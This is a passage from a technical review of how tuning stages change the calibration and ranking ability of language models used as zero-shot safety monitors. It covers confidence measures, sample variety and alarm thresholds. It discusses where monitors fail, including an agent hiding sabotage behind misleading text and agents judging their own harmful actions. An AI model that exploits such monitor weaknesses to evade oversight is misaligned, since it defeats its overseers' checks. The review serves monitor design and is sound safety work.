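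Zhu and colleagues then tuned another base model, LLaMA-7B, on one of two sets of example replies. An OpenAI model generated the 52,000 examples in Alpaca from 175 human-written tasks, while volunteers wrote OpenAssistant. Tuning on either set generally worsened calibration, and further passes over the data worsened it more. Alpaca worsened calibration more than an equal amount of OpenAssistant data, which the researchers tentatively attribute to Alpaca's repetitiveness. On MMLU, one pass over OpenAssistant improved calibration over the base model, but later passes undid the gain, as would be expected if the model were overfitting to a small dataset.

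The final experiment applied RLHF to the model already trained for three epochs on Alpaca, using a reward model trained on GPT-4's rankings of replies. ECE did not get significantly worse, even after three epochs of RLHF. So instruction tuning can cause much of the miscalibration that people tend to blame on RLHF.

I would not read this as showing that RLHF is harmless, and here the setup matters.

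The starting model was already the worst calibrated of the group, so RLHF had less room to make its calibration worse. The RLHF run also used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. Zhu and colleagues found that LoRA protects calibration during instruction tuning, and it may have done the same during RLHF.

The starting model also affects whether RLHF works. Mukobi and colleagues ran RLHF from plain LLaMA-7B, from a version tuned on the preferred replies in about 50,000 comparisons, and from a version tuned on about 12,000 instructions. From plain LLaMA, RLHF did not raise the reward on new prompts. From the instruction-tuned version, it beat sampling 16 replies and keeping the best. When the researchers varied the training settings, 37% of RLHF runs diverged and only 15% increased the reward. A calibration measurement taken after RLHF therefore means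 little unless the training raised the reward.

Their alternative method, SuperHF, samples a batch of replies, keeps the one that the reward model rates highest, and trains on it with cross-entropy. It also penalizes the new model for giving low probability to text that the original model would produce. They report better calibration for SuperHF than for RLHF, which suggests that the loss of calibration depends on how a developer optimizes the reward as well as on the reward itself.

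### Six base models and their tuned versions

People usually prompt a tuned model through a chat template, which marks the user's and the assistant's turns, but give a base model plain text. Most comparisons of base and tuned models therefore change the weights and the format together. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) separates the two changes by giving MMLU questions to the base model, to the tuned model without the template, and to the tuned model with it. It tests a smaller and a larger model from each of three families (Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3).

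They first read confidence directly from the probabilities of the letters A to D. Then they showed the model one option at a time and asked about it in three ways: P(True), a percentage, and a phrase from "very low" to "very high", which they converted to a number between 0 and 1. Averaged over the six models, the ECE was:

| Source of the confidence | Base | Tuned, no template | Tuned, with template |
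|---|---|---|---|
| Letter probabilities | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 |
| P(True) | 0.096 | 0.272 | 0.288 |
| Stated percentage | 0.393 | 0.548 | 0.608 |
| Stated phrase | 0.340 | 0.453 | 0.501 |

Tuning the weights raised the expected calibration error (ECE) of the letter probabilities by about 13 points, and applying the template raised it by just under 3 more. Over the same steps, the models' accuracy on the exam rose from 68% to 73%.

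The effect of tuning varied widely around these averages. Tuning added only 0.022 to the ECE of Llama 3.1 70B but 0.322 to that of Gemma 3 4B. In all three families, it raised ECE less in the larger model. For Llama 3.1 8B, the template added 0.049 and tuning added 0.051. An operator who knows only that a monitor runs on a tuned model can't tell from these results whether its probabilities are slightly or badly wrong.

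The last three rows are not directly comparable with the first because the researchers asked about every option separately. Three out of four of the answers shown to the model were therefore wrong, so a model that always replied "100%" would have an ECE of 0.75. Gemma 3 4B came close to this with the template, with an ECE of 0.713 for stated percentages. But in all six pairs, the tuned model did worse than the base model for all three ways of asking, with or without the template.

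The template had no consistent effect on P(True), the measure most like a monitor's score. It lowered ECE for three of the tuned models and raised it for the other three, so removing the template from a monitor's prompt is not a dependable fix.

### More confidence in the model's own answers

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also tested whether it matters who appears to have given an answer. They placed the same answer either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had written it, or in the user's message. Then they asked the model how likely the answer was to be correct.

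Confidence was higher when the answer appeared as the model's own, by an average of 16 points for P(True), 18 for stated percentages and 27 for phrases. ECE rose by 10, 18 and 26 points, respectively. The effect varied a lot, and for Llama 3.1 70B the stated percentage rose by only 1.5 points. It also appeared on math problems, questions about common misconceptions, and MMLU questions without listed options. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the P(True) gap was about 8 points.

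The result is the opposite of what we would expect from sycophancy, since a model that defers to users should be more confident in the user's answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the model treats having given an answer as evidence for it. A difference in wording may also contribute, because one prompt in the percentage version asks about "your answer" and the other about "the answer".

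Moving the answer to the user's message reduced overconfidence but did not eliminate it. The probabilities of a question's four options should add up to 100%. Depending on how the researchers asked, the average total ranged from about 198% to 315% when the answers appeared as the model's own, and from about 135% to 243% when they appeared as the user's.

Monitors usually read another system's text inside the user's message, so the own-answer effect should not ordinarily inflate their scores. It may also matter little whether the monitor and the monitored agent are copies of the same model. The researchers inserted the answers themselves, including the wrong ones, so the effect seems to depend on the turn in which the text appears rather than on whether the model wrote it.

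Two designs are more vulnerable to this effect. One asks an agent, at the end of its own conversation, whether it has done anything harmful. If the effect carries over from exam answers to actions, the agent's score will be too low. The other asks a monitor for a verdict and then, in the same conversation, how confident it is in that verdict. A simple precaution would be to ask about confidence in a new prompt that presents the verdict as somebody else's.

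Neither change would repair the token-probability score itself. A monitor produces that score before it gives any answer, and the letter probabilities whose ECE rose by 13 points were also produced before any answer.

### From base model to reinforcement learning, checkpoint by checkpoint

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, tested two series of models that have a published checkpoint after every training stage. Zephyr starts from Mistral-7B and adds supervised tuning, then DPO. Tülu 3 starts from Llama-3.1-8B and adds supervised tuning, DPO, and finally reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Every checkpoint answered the same 22,267 factual questions, many of them about obscure people and works.

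They recorded two properties of the first token of each answer. Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread:

entropy = −sum of P(token) × log P(token)

The entropy of a yes/no answer is 0.69 when the two options are equally likely, 0.61 when one has a probability of 0.7, and 0.20 when one has a probability of 0.95. The margin is the gap between the two highest logits. The paper also measures confidence in a whole answer as the geometric mean of its token probabilities, and counts the wrong answers with a confidence of at least 0.95. The last column below is calculated from the paper's percentages of right and wrong answers above that level.

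| Checkpoint | First-token entropy | First-token margin | Wrong answers at 0.95 or above | Accuracy at 0.95 or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B base | 3.148 | 1.586 | 186 | 94% |
| + supervised tuning | 1.981 | 1.466 | 13 | 86% |
| + DPO (Zephyr) | 0.698 | 3.847 | 655 | 83% |
| Llama-3.1-8B base | 3.625 | 1.256 | 63 | 96% |
| + supervised tuning | 2.818 | 1.465 | 258 | 92% |
| + DPO | 2.150 | 1.776 | 621 | 88% |
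| + reinforcement learning (Tülu 3) | 1.936 | 2.024 | 852 | 87% |

Huang and colleagues emphasize the number of confident errors, which grew more than thirteenfold in the Tülu 3 line. Much of this growth occurred because the model was confident far more often. The share of answers with confidence above 0.95 rose from about 7% to 28%, and most of the additional ones were right. Accuracy among these answers fell from 96% to 87%, which is overconfidence but a much smaller change than the growth in the error count. Supervised tuning and DPO each account for about four points of the fall, and reinforcement learning for about two.

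The Zephyr line is harder to interpret because its replies changed length. After supervised tuning, the model answered in sentences averaging 10 to 13 tokens instead of 3. Words such as "The" and "is" have many plausible alternatives, so they lower the average probability of the whole reply, which is why only 13 wrong answers reached 0.95. At a threshold of 0.80, the supervised model made 1,473 confident errors, compared with 1,341 for the base model. The low first-token entropy after DPO may also partly reflect style, since a model that always opens with a full sentence can assign a high probability to its first word even when it assigns a low one to its answer. Tülu 3's replies stayed at about three tokens throughout, so its figures are better evidence.

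The paper's tables are also inconsistent with one another. The Llama-3.1-8B base model has 23, 38 or 63 confident errors on the same questions, depending on the table. Tuning lowers Mistral-7B's accuracy in one table and raises it in another. The direction of the changes is more reliable than the exact multiples.

In a separate experiment, Huang and colleagues varied only the amount of preference tuning, giving Mistral-7B ten passes of DPO over a small set of preference pairs. Between the first pass and the tenth, the margin grew from 3.61 to 4.51 and ECE rose from 0.282 to 0.410. Accuracy fell by about 5 points, which accounts for over a third of the rise in ECE. The rest came from higher confidence. They call the ten passes a stress test. On Qwen3-8B, DPO did not cause runaway growth in the margin.

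For the last stage, Jin, Gao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on math problems with checkable answers (*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, 2025). Before training, the model generally gave higher probabilities to its correct responses than to its incorrect ones. Training raised both probabilities and narrowed the gap between them. When the researchers added an entropy term to the training objective, penalizing entropy made this overconfidence worse and rewarding entropy reduced it.

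In another run, they adjusted this term during training to keep entropy near its original level. Accuracy on a competition math test kept improving and exceeded that of the ordinary run, so better answers did not require the loss of entropy, at least on this test. Training on less varied problems also lowered entropy, which resembles Zhu and colleagues' finding about repetitive instruction data.

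Lower entropy does not necessarily mean worse calibration, because a model that has become more accurate should also be more certain. If tuning sharpens all the probabilities in the same way, the damage may also be easy to undo, since a single temperature largely corrected the early RLHF model. The narrowing gap that Jin and colleagues found is more worrying than the fall in entropy, because it means that confidence distinguished less well between right and wrong responses.

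### Less variety between samples

A monitor that uses the share of "yes" answers among several samples works only if the samples differ when the model is uncertain. *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) measured token entropy and the variety of samples on questions about common misconceptions. For the Zephyr line, average entropy over all the tokens of a reply fell from 1.175 in the base model to 1.055 after supervised tuning and 0.776 after DPO, which is 66% of the base model's value. Huang and colleagues measured entropy at the first token in the same line and found that the finished model had only 22% of the base model's entropy. The first token is the relevant one for a monitor that answers immediately, though neither study used yes/no verdicts.

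To measure variety, Liu sampled ten replies to each of 200 questions and grouped those with similar wording.

| Line | Average groups: base | After supervised tuning | Finished model | Questions with a single group, finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | 9.28 | 8.63 | 8.01 | 4.0% |
| Tülu 3 | 9.46 | 9.02 | 9.31 | 0.5% |

Liu concludes that DPO is the main cause of the loss of variety. In Zephyr, the share of questions on which all ten replies fell into one group rose from 0% to 1.5% after supervised tuning and to 4.0% after DPO, which supports this conclusion. But the average number of groups fell by about 0.6 at each stage, so that measure doesn't single out DPO. In the Tülu 3 line, variety fell slightly after supervised tuning and then mostly recovered over the later stages.

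Other models lost far more groups. Qwen3-14B fell from 9.26 groups to 3.58, and the share of questions with a single group rose from 1% to 28.5%. Qwen's developers have not published a checkpoint from between the two stages, so nobody outside the company can tell which stage caused the drop.

The figures also depend on reply length. In a smaller test on Qwen3-14B, 32% of questions produced a single group when Liu cut replies off at 40 tokens, but only 8% did at 200 tokens. Longer replies can differ more in wording, even if they make the same claim.

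If preference tuning has made the outputs of a monitor that reasons before its verdict less varied, ten samples may all follow the same reasoning and reach the same verdict. The share of samples that flag the transcript is then exactly 0 or 1, and drawing more samples will not help much. An operator can check for this without labels by running the monitor ten times on each of a few ambiguous transcripts.

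### Why the results disagree

In *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026) found that instruction tuning had an inconsistent effect on calibration and did not always harm it. They evaluated 41 models with up to 9 billion parameters on sorting users' requests into categories, such as labelling "Set an alarm for 7am" as "alarm_set". They measured calibration on 500 requests to a voice assistant, with 60 possible labels.

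This task resembles zero-shot monitoring in that the model has to apply categories from its prompt to somebody else's text without worked examples. Base models are at a disadvantage because they may continue the prompt with something other than a label. Ganesh and colleagues let the models write freely and counted only exact matches as correct, so a base model that confidently wrote a sensible but wrongly formatted reply would look overconfident. Tuning can therefore improve measured calibration just by teaching the model to answer in the expected format.

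Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues avoided this problem in their first test by reading the probabilities of the four letters, whatever else the model might have written. A monitor that normalizes over "yes" and "no" does the same, so their result is probably the better guide to token-probability scores. The intent-classification result is probably a better guide to monitors that write out a category.

Prompt format had a much larger effect in Huang and colleagues' experiments than in those of Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues. Tuned Mistral-7B made 1,630 errors with confidence above 0.95 when given the chat template and 864 when given a bare question, compared with 63 for the base model. For Llama-3-8B, the counts were 637, 108 and 18. Huang and colleagues conclude that the weights account for most of the overconfidence, but for Llama the bare prompt removed about 85% of the excess errors over the base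 model. The bare prompt also lacked the two worked examples that the base model received, so the template was not the only difference. These error counts can change a lot when probabilities move slightly, whereas ECE averages over all confidence levels.

Definitions of ECE differ too. Suppose a model gives its favorite option 0.97 and the other three 0.01 each, and the favorite is right 70% of the time. If ECE counts only the favorite, it is 0.27. If it counts all four options, a quarter of the scores are too high by 0.27. The other three-quarters are too low by 0.09, because those options share the remaining 30% of correct answers:

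ECE over all options = 0.25 × 0.27 + 0.75 × 0.09 = 0.135

OpenAI's plots counted all the answer options, which gives half the expected calibration error (ECE) of counting only the model's favorite answers, even though the probabilities are the same. GPT-4's ECE of 0.074 might therefore correspond to about 0.15 for favorites alone.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues say their ECE covers all four options, but their larger values for letter probabilities don't fit this. With the template, Gemma 3 4B answered 58% of questions correctly and had an ECE of 0.421. A model that was always completely certain and had that accuracy would have an ECE of 0.42 for its top choices alone and 0.21 over all options. It seems likely that the published letter-probability figures cover only the top choice. This doesn't affect their comparison of base and tuned models, but it does affect any comparison of their 0.220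 with GPT-4's 0.074.

### Which comparisons isolate preference tuning

A comparison isolates preference tuning only if both models have had the same pretraining and supervised tuning.

| Comparison | What differs between the models | Isolates preference tuning? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 report | Everything after pretraining | No |
| Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues | Everything after pretraining, with the template tested separately | No |
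| Ganesh and colleagues | Everything after pretraining | No |
| Zhu and colleagues, RLHF runs | RLHF, through a small set of added weights | Yes |
| Huang and colleagues, supervised and DPO checkpoints | DPO | Yes |
| Huang and colleagues, ten passes | Number of DPO passes | Yes |
| Liu, Zephyr line | DPO | Yes |
| Liu, Tülu 3 line | DPO and reinforcement learning together | No |
| Jin and colleagues | Reinforcement learning on checkable answers | No |

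Nakkiran and colleagues' comparison of Mistral-7B checkpoints also isolates DPO. Cruz and colleagues, however, found polarized risk scores by comparing base models with finished ones.

The comparisons that isolate preference tuning all use models of about 7 or 8 billion parameters, and their results differ on how much harm it does. Zhu and colleagues found no significant harm from a light form of RLHF. The DPO results show more overconfidence, but how much more depends on the model and the length of training. The large increases in Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' results reflect all stages of tuning combined, so an operator can't assume that using a checkpoint from before preference tuning would avoid them. In the Tülu 3 line, such a checkpoint would have avoided only a little over half of the fall in accuracy among the most confident answers.

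## Whether tuned models still rank cases correctly

An overconfident monitor can still be good at flagging harmful transcripts. Flagging only involves comparing each score with a threshold, so the monitor needs to score harmful transcripts above harmless ones. If tuning changes the scores but keeps their order, the operator can move the threshold and flag the same transcripts as before.

### Why a common distortion preserves the order

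If tuning replaces every score s with f(s), where f is strictly increasing, the transcripts stay in the same order. AUROC depends only on that order, so it doesn't change. The operator can also keep flagging the same transcripts by changing the threshold from t to f(t).

For example, multiplying all the log-odds by five turns scores of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 into 0.12, 0.50 and 0.99. A threshold of 0.6 on the old scores corresponds to 0.88 on the new ones.

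This argument holds only if f is the same function for every transcript. Preference tuning doesn't guarantee that, because a reward for caution can raise the log-odds of some transcripts more than others.

The cost can be large even if the monitor still ranks similar transcripts well. Suppose a monitor reads coding sessions and ordinary chats, and half of the harmful cases and half of the harmless ones come from each. Within each kind, its AUROC is 0.9. Now suppose tuning raises the score of every coding session above that of every chat. The harmful–harmless pairs fall into four equal groups:

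| Harmful case | Harmless case | Share of pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | Coding | 0.9 |
| Chat | Chat | 0.9 |
| Coding | Chat | 1.0 |
| Chat | Coding | 0.0 |

The overall AUROC is the average, 0.7. A single threshold would do badly, but an operator who noticed the problem could recover most of the loss by setting a separate threshold for each kind of transcript.

Tuning can also improve how a model ranks cases, because it teaches the model to answer the question in its prompt. The net effect on AUROC could therefore be positive or negative, and can only be determined by measurement.

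### A test on census records

A 2024 study by Cruz and colleagues is the closest test of zero-shot risk scoring with matched base and tuned models. They turned individual records from a large US Census Bureau survey into short lists of sentences. In the main task, a model saw ten details about a person, including age, occupation, education and weekly working hours, and had to predict whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year.

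The prompt offered the two answers as options A and B. The researchers computed a token-probability score for the higher income, as a monitor does for "yes". Models tend to favor an option because of its position, so the researchers ran each prompt in both orders and averaged the scores. They tested 17 models on data on 160,000 people: eight base models with 2 billion to 141 billion parameters, the tuned version of each, and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, which has no public base version.

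| Model | AUROC, base | AUROC, tuned | ECE, base | ECE, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Yi 34B | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.24 | 0.61 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

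AUROC did not fall in any of the eight pairs, but calibration got worse in six. The most striking case is Gemma 7B, which after tuning predicted a high income for everyone with high confidence. Only 37% of its verdicts were right at a threshold of 0.5, but its AUROC was 0.84, better than the 0.79 of a logistic regression fitted to 1.5 million labelled records. A higher threshold would have made Gemma 7B a fairly good classifier.

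Base models gave most people scores in a narrow band around 0.5, while tuned models often gave scores near 0 or 1. Tuning did not change Llama 3 70B's AUROC, but its average confidence went from 0.07 below its accuracy to 0.22 above it.

Two models with equal AUROCs can still rank people differently, because they may get different pairs wrong. But Cruz and colleagues also shuffled one detail at a time among the people and measured how far AUROC fell. The details that mattered most were similar for the base and tuned versions of a model. This suggests that tuning mostly changed the scale of the scores, and that the ranking still depended on much the same information.

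Tuning stretched the scores even when the models had little information. The researchers gave Mixtral 8x7B two to ten details about each person, starting with place of birth and race. However many details they gave, the standard deviation of the scores was between 0.02 and 0.06 for the base model and between 0.16 and 0.41 for the tuned one.

### Where the census results are less reassuring

Cruz and colleagues ran four more tasks: predicting whether a person had a job, had moved in the past year, had a long commute or had public health insurance. Across all five tasks, which give 40 comparisons between a base model and its tuned version, tuning usually made ranking somewhat better and calibration worse. It raised AUROC in 29 comparisons, lowered it in eight and left it unchanged in three. It also raised ECE in 29.

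Tuning can sometimes make a model's ranking much worse. On the employment task, it lowered AUROC for four of the eight models, and the average fell from 0.75 to 0.70. Mixtral 8x22B dropped from 0.86 to 0.60, although its AUROC on the income task had not changed. Gemma 2B dropped from 0.63 to 0.42, which is below chance. An operator could not have predicted these drops from the income results.

The researchers also tried a prompt that asked for the probability as a number. They began the answer with "0." and took the model's most likely digits. On the income task, this lowered GPT-4o mini's ECE from 0.24 to 0.05, but also lowered its AUROC from 0.85 to 0.83. ECE improved for eight of the nine tuned models, while AUROC fell for eight and stayed the same for one. AUROC probably fell because the models wrote only a few different numbers, which produced many tied scores. The prompt did not consistently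 help base models, and the AUROC of the base Llama 3 8B fell from 0.81 to 0.63.

On the employment task, though, the numeric prompt raised the tuned Mixtral 8x22B's AUROC to 0.87, from 0.60 for the letter probabilities, and cut its ECE from 0.38 to 0.06. The model evidently still had the information it needed to rank people, but the probabilities it gave A and B didn't reflect it. A low AUROC from one prompt format is therefore weak evidence that tuning has damaged a model's ability to rank cases.

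Tuning also seems not to stretch all scores by the same function. The tuned versions of Mixtral 8x22B and Yi 34B, the two worst cases, scored Black people on average 0.17 and 0.13 lower than Asian people with the same actual chance of a high income. The curves for different racial groups looked more alike in the base models. Part of the gap may still come from stretching, because base scores fall in a narrow band and spreading them out would enlarge a small difference between groups. That part would not change the order. But any gap between groups at the same true probability puts some pairs in the wrong order, and a monitor might have a similar gap between security work and office work.

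I put moderate weight on this study. It is more than two years old, and its models predate the heavy use of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. A census record is also much shorter and tidier than an agent's transcript. Most importantly, predicting someone's income gives a model little reason to refuse or express caution, whereas preference tuning directly rewards caution about harmful material. Distortions that vary between inputs could therefore be larger in monitoring.

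A newer study covers many more tasks but includes no base models. In *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025) tested four tuned models on 31 datasets from areas such as finance, medicine and transportation. The median AUROC was 0.72 for GPT-4o mini and 0.82 for the larger GPT-4o, but individual results ranged from below chance to above 0.9. Many of the models' scores were consistently too high or consistently too low within a task, even when the ranking was good. An operator can correct that kind of error with labelled cases.

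Ren and colleagues created 285 extra tasks by having the models predict other columns of the same datasets. For GPT-4o mini, differences between datasets explained only 19% of the variation in AUROC, and the rest was variation between tasks on the same dataset. Much of that remaining variation arises because some columns are harder to predict than others. Still, a monitor that ranks transcripts well for sabotage may rank the same transcripts badly for data theft, so an operator should test each kind of harm separately.

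### Ranking a model's own answers

Studies of question answering also find that miscalibrated probabilities can help predict which answers are right. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, had 14 chat models answer about 21,000 multiple-choice questions in two wordings. They used the probability of the chosen letter to predict whether the answer was right. Most models were clearly overconfident. AUROC ranged from 0.52 for Falcon 7B, the weakest model, to 0.86 for GPT-4 Turbo, the strongest.

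More accurate models generally had higher AUROCs, with a correlation of 0.83, but accuracy had no detectable relationship with calibration error. This suggests that ranking improves as models become more capable, even if calibration doesn't. The relationship between accuracy and AUROC is loose, though. Mixtral 8x7B answered more questions correctly than Llama 3 8B (69% versus 59%) but had a lower AUROC (0.62 versus 0.71).

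Twenty labelled questions were enough to make use of the ranking. The researchers used them to choose a threshold for each model and had it abstain below that threshold. A correct answer earned one point and a wrong one lost two. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score rose from 1.7 to 27.0 points per 100 questions.

The models ranked cases much less accurately on WinoGrande, one of the five benchmarks. Its questions are designed to mislead models with ambiguous pronouns. The average AUROC was 0.58, compared with 0.67 to 0.72 on the other four, although the models answered a similar share of its questions correctly. An agent trying to hide sabotage also produces misleading text, so average results on ordinary questions may overstate how well the models would rank cases in monitoring.

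Plaut and colleagues show that some information about uncertainty survives fine-tuning. They conclude that fine-tuning distorts this information without erasing it, but they tested no base models, so they can't show how much tuning removed.

*Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs* (Nguyen, 2026) tested tuned versions of Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1 and Mistral with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The average log-probability of an answer's tokens was the best zero-shot predictor of whether the answer was correct. Its AUROC was between 0.65 and 0.71 on a ten-option exam benchmark and averaged 0.78 on trivia.

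A yes/no question did worse. Nguyen asked each model whether it was confident that it could answer correctly, and normalized the probability of "yes" as a monitor does. This score had an average AUROC of 0.61 on the exam and 0.70 on trivia. A monitor's judgment should be easier, because its prompt contains the whole transcript, while these models were asked about answers they hadn't written yet.

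Labelled training data did not reliably help. A classifier trained on 1,000 questions from an exam benchmark predicted correctness on that benchmark with an average AUROC of 0.66, about as well as the log-probability, but its AUROC fell to 0.55 on trivia. When an operator's traffic changes often, an imperfect zero-shot score may rank new cases better than a classifier trained on old ones.

These AUROCs are above chance but not high, so a score that still predicts correctness may not predict it well enough to rely on. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews the literature and finds that AUROC for separating right from wrong factual answers mostly lies between 0.70 and 0.85. In its simulation, with an AUROC of 0.71, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the correct answers.

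### How reinforcement learning reversed one kind of confidence

*Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives a controlled example in which the ranking failed. The researchers trained three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an already tuned model, on the same collection of math problems. The first learned by imitating correct solutions from a larger model. The second was trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. The third wrote its own solutions and learned to match the larger model's token probabilities on them, a method called on-policy distillation.

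Before a model began its solution, they measured how sharply peaked its probabilities were for the first token:

confidence = −(1/k) × sum of log P(token) over the k most likely tokens

Despite the minus sign, the score rises as the distribution becomes more peaked. With k = 2, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give a confidence of 0.69, and probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give 2.31. The second score is higher because the unlikely token has a very negative logarithm, which dominates the average.

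The researchers then tested whether this confidence predicted which problems the model would solve. They counted a problem as solved if the most common answer among many sampled solutions was right. The average covers four benchmarks, and MATH500 is the largest and gives the most stable results.

| Version | Average AUROC | AUROC on MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| Original tuned model | 0.594 | 0.613 |
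| Imitation of solutions | 0.526 | 0.580 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.320 | 0.255 |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 0.734 |

After reinforcement learning, the model was usually more confident before problems it went on to fail than before those it solved. No increasing function of the original score could have produced this ranking. The score still contained useful information, since reversing its sign would give an average AUROC of 0.680, the best of the four. However, labelled cases would be needed to know that the score should be reversed.

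The same model's confidence was useful after it had finished reasoning. When Li and colleagues kept only the 10% of solutions with the highest average token confidence and took the most common answer among them, accuracy rose from 57.4% to 62.8%. The same procedure lowered accuracy by about five points for the imitation and distillation versions. How developers train a model therefore affects where in its output the probabilities are informative.

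This confidence differs from a harm score in three ways. Like answer confidence, it is equally high for a near-certain "no" and a near-certain "yes". The first token of a math solution usually just starts a sentence, whereas a monitor's first token is its verdict. And this confidence predicts whether the model itself will succeed, while a harm score estimates whether someone else's text is harmful.

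The experiment also doesn't test preference tuning, since the original model had already been tuned and the later training rewarded correct answers. But it shows that later training can reverse the ranking given by a first-token score. These scores therefore warrant caution in monitors built on models trained to reason before answering.

Calibration can improve while ranking gets worse, so a developer who tracks only calibration can miss the decline. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) studied reinforcement learning methods that train models to state their confidence. With the standard approach, ECE and the Brier score improved over training while AUROC declined.

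### Base and tuned models on harmful content

At least one newer study, *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework of Alignment Techniques for LLMs* (Azmat, Abbas and colleagues, 2025), directly compares base and tuned models on detecting harm. The researchers showed models from three families a user's message and an assistant's reply, and asked whether the reply was harmful, yes or no. They used three sets of replies labelled for harm.

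| Model | BeaverTails, base → tuned | SafeRLHF, base → tuned | XSTest, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.520 → 0.811 | 0.657 → 0.794 | 0.596 → 0.752 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 0.778 → 0.875 | 0.677 → 0.861 | 0.681 → 0.961 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.555 → 0.809 | 0.657 → 0.702 | 0.528 → 0.817 |

The tuned model had the higher AUROC in all nine comparisons, even when the base models were given four labelled examples. This is the most relevant evidence here for a zero-shot monitor, and it goes against the idea that tuning generally ruins the ranking of harmful cases.

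The models' yes/no verdicts were unreliable even when they ranked cases well. On BeaverTails, the tuned Mistral 7B had an AUROC of 0.809 but caught only 23% of the harmful replies. The base model caught 94%, mainly because it labeled nearly everything harmful. With a lower threshold, the tuned model would have been a much better monitor than the base model.

The size of the improvement is less certain than its direction. Azmat and colleagues gave the base models one short instruction and the tuned models a longer prompt that defined the risk, so some of the difference may come from the prompts. The tuned models may also have learned from safety data that resembles these benchmarks.

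Results were mixed on a fourth set, which concerns whether replies refuse a request. Tuning lowered AUROC from 0.759 to 0.354 for Llama and from 0.477 to 0.396 for Mistral, but raised it from 0.348 to 0.540 for Granite. These numbers are hard to interpret because a reply can be harmless without being a refusal, such as a helpful answer to an innocent question. A good harm score therefore need not separate refusals from other replies.

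Tuning probably helped mostly by teaching the models to answer the question rather than teaching them what harm is. *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026) detected harmful prompts from models' internal states, without asking the models for a verdict. In two families of very small Qwen models, detection worked slightly better on the base versions than on the tuned ones, by 0.015 and 0.017 in AUROC. It also worked about as well on models that had lost their ability to refuse harmful requests as on the ordinary chat models. Models seem to have the information needed to recognize harm before tuning, at least for plainly harmful prompts.

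Evidence from a different judging task fits this explanation. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) had models score texts against written criteria and checked how often a real text outscored a scrambled one. A 12-billion-parameter base model fell short of the required 0.80 on all three tasks, while its tuned version passed. A base model that can't reliably apply a rubric would be a poor zero-shot monitor even if it were well calibrated on trivia.

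None of these studies involves agents that misbehave over long transcripts. No published study appears to have compared a base model with its preference-tuned version using the same monitoring prompt on such transcripts, or to have isolated the effect of preference tuning on the ranking of harm scores.

### When to expect the order to survive

Tuning is most likely to preserve the ranking of cases when a capable model judges similar transcripts and gives its verdict immediately. There are then few ways for tuning to shift some cases' scores more than others, and the first token gives the judgment the operator wants. The income task and the harm benchmarks roughly fit this description.

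The risk of misranking is greater when a monitor reads very different kinds of transcripts, because tuning may have made the model more suspicious of some topics than others. It is also greater when the score comes from a token that precedes the model's reasoning. Extreme overconfidence can also disrupt the ranking if many scores become so close to 0 or 1 that the computer rounds them to the same number, which leaves those cases tied.

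Sometimes tuning has little to do with the failure because the transcript doesn't contain the answer. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, the tuned judge with an AUROC of 0.433 had to determine whether an agent had completed a customer-service task. Success depended on the final state of a database, and a successful run could end with the same polite handover to a human as a failed one. Replacing the judge with a base model would not have supplied the missing information. Counting the steps in each run gave an AUROC of 0.716, and a detector that compared the agent's internal states with those from successful runs reached 0.787.

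Operators can check for uneven distortion by computing AUROC for each kind of transcript and for all of them together. If AUROC is high within each kind but much lower overall, the scores are probably shifted by different amounts, and a separate threshold for each kind should help. If it is low within a single kind, they should try another prompt format before concluding that the model ranks poorly, since changing the format raised Mixtral 8x22B's AUROC from 0.60 to 0.87. Both checks need labelled harmful cases. Operators who have none can look at the distribution of the model's scores on unlabelled cases, which Ren and colleagues found to be a useful indication of how well the model would rank them. Asking the model to rate its own skill was much less reliable.

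## Alarm thresholds when harmful cases are rare

AUROC averages over every possible threshold, but an operator has to pick one. Nearly all the transcripts that a deployed monitor reads are harmless, so only thresholds with very low false-positive rates are useful, and these contribute little to the average. Suppose a monitor reads 100,000 transcripts, 100 of them harmful, at a threshold that catches 80% of the harmful ones and has a false-positive rate of 1%:

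true alarms = 0.80 × 100 = 80

false alarms = 0.01 × 99,900 = 999

Only about 7% of the alarms are for harmful cases. For half of them to be for harmful cases at the same detection rate, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.08%.

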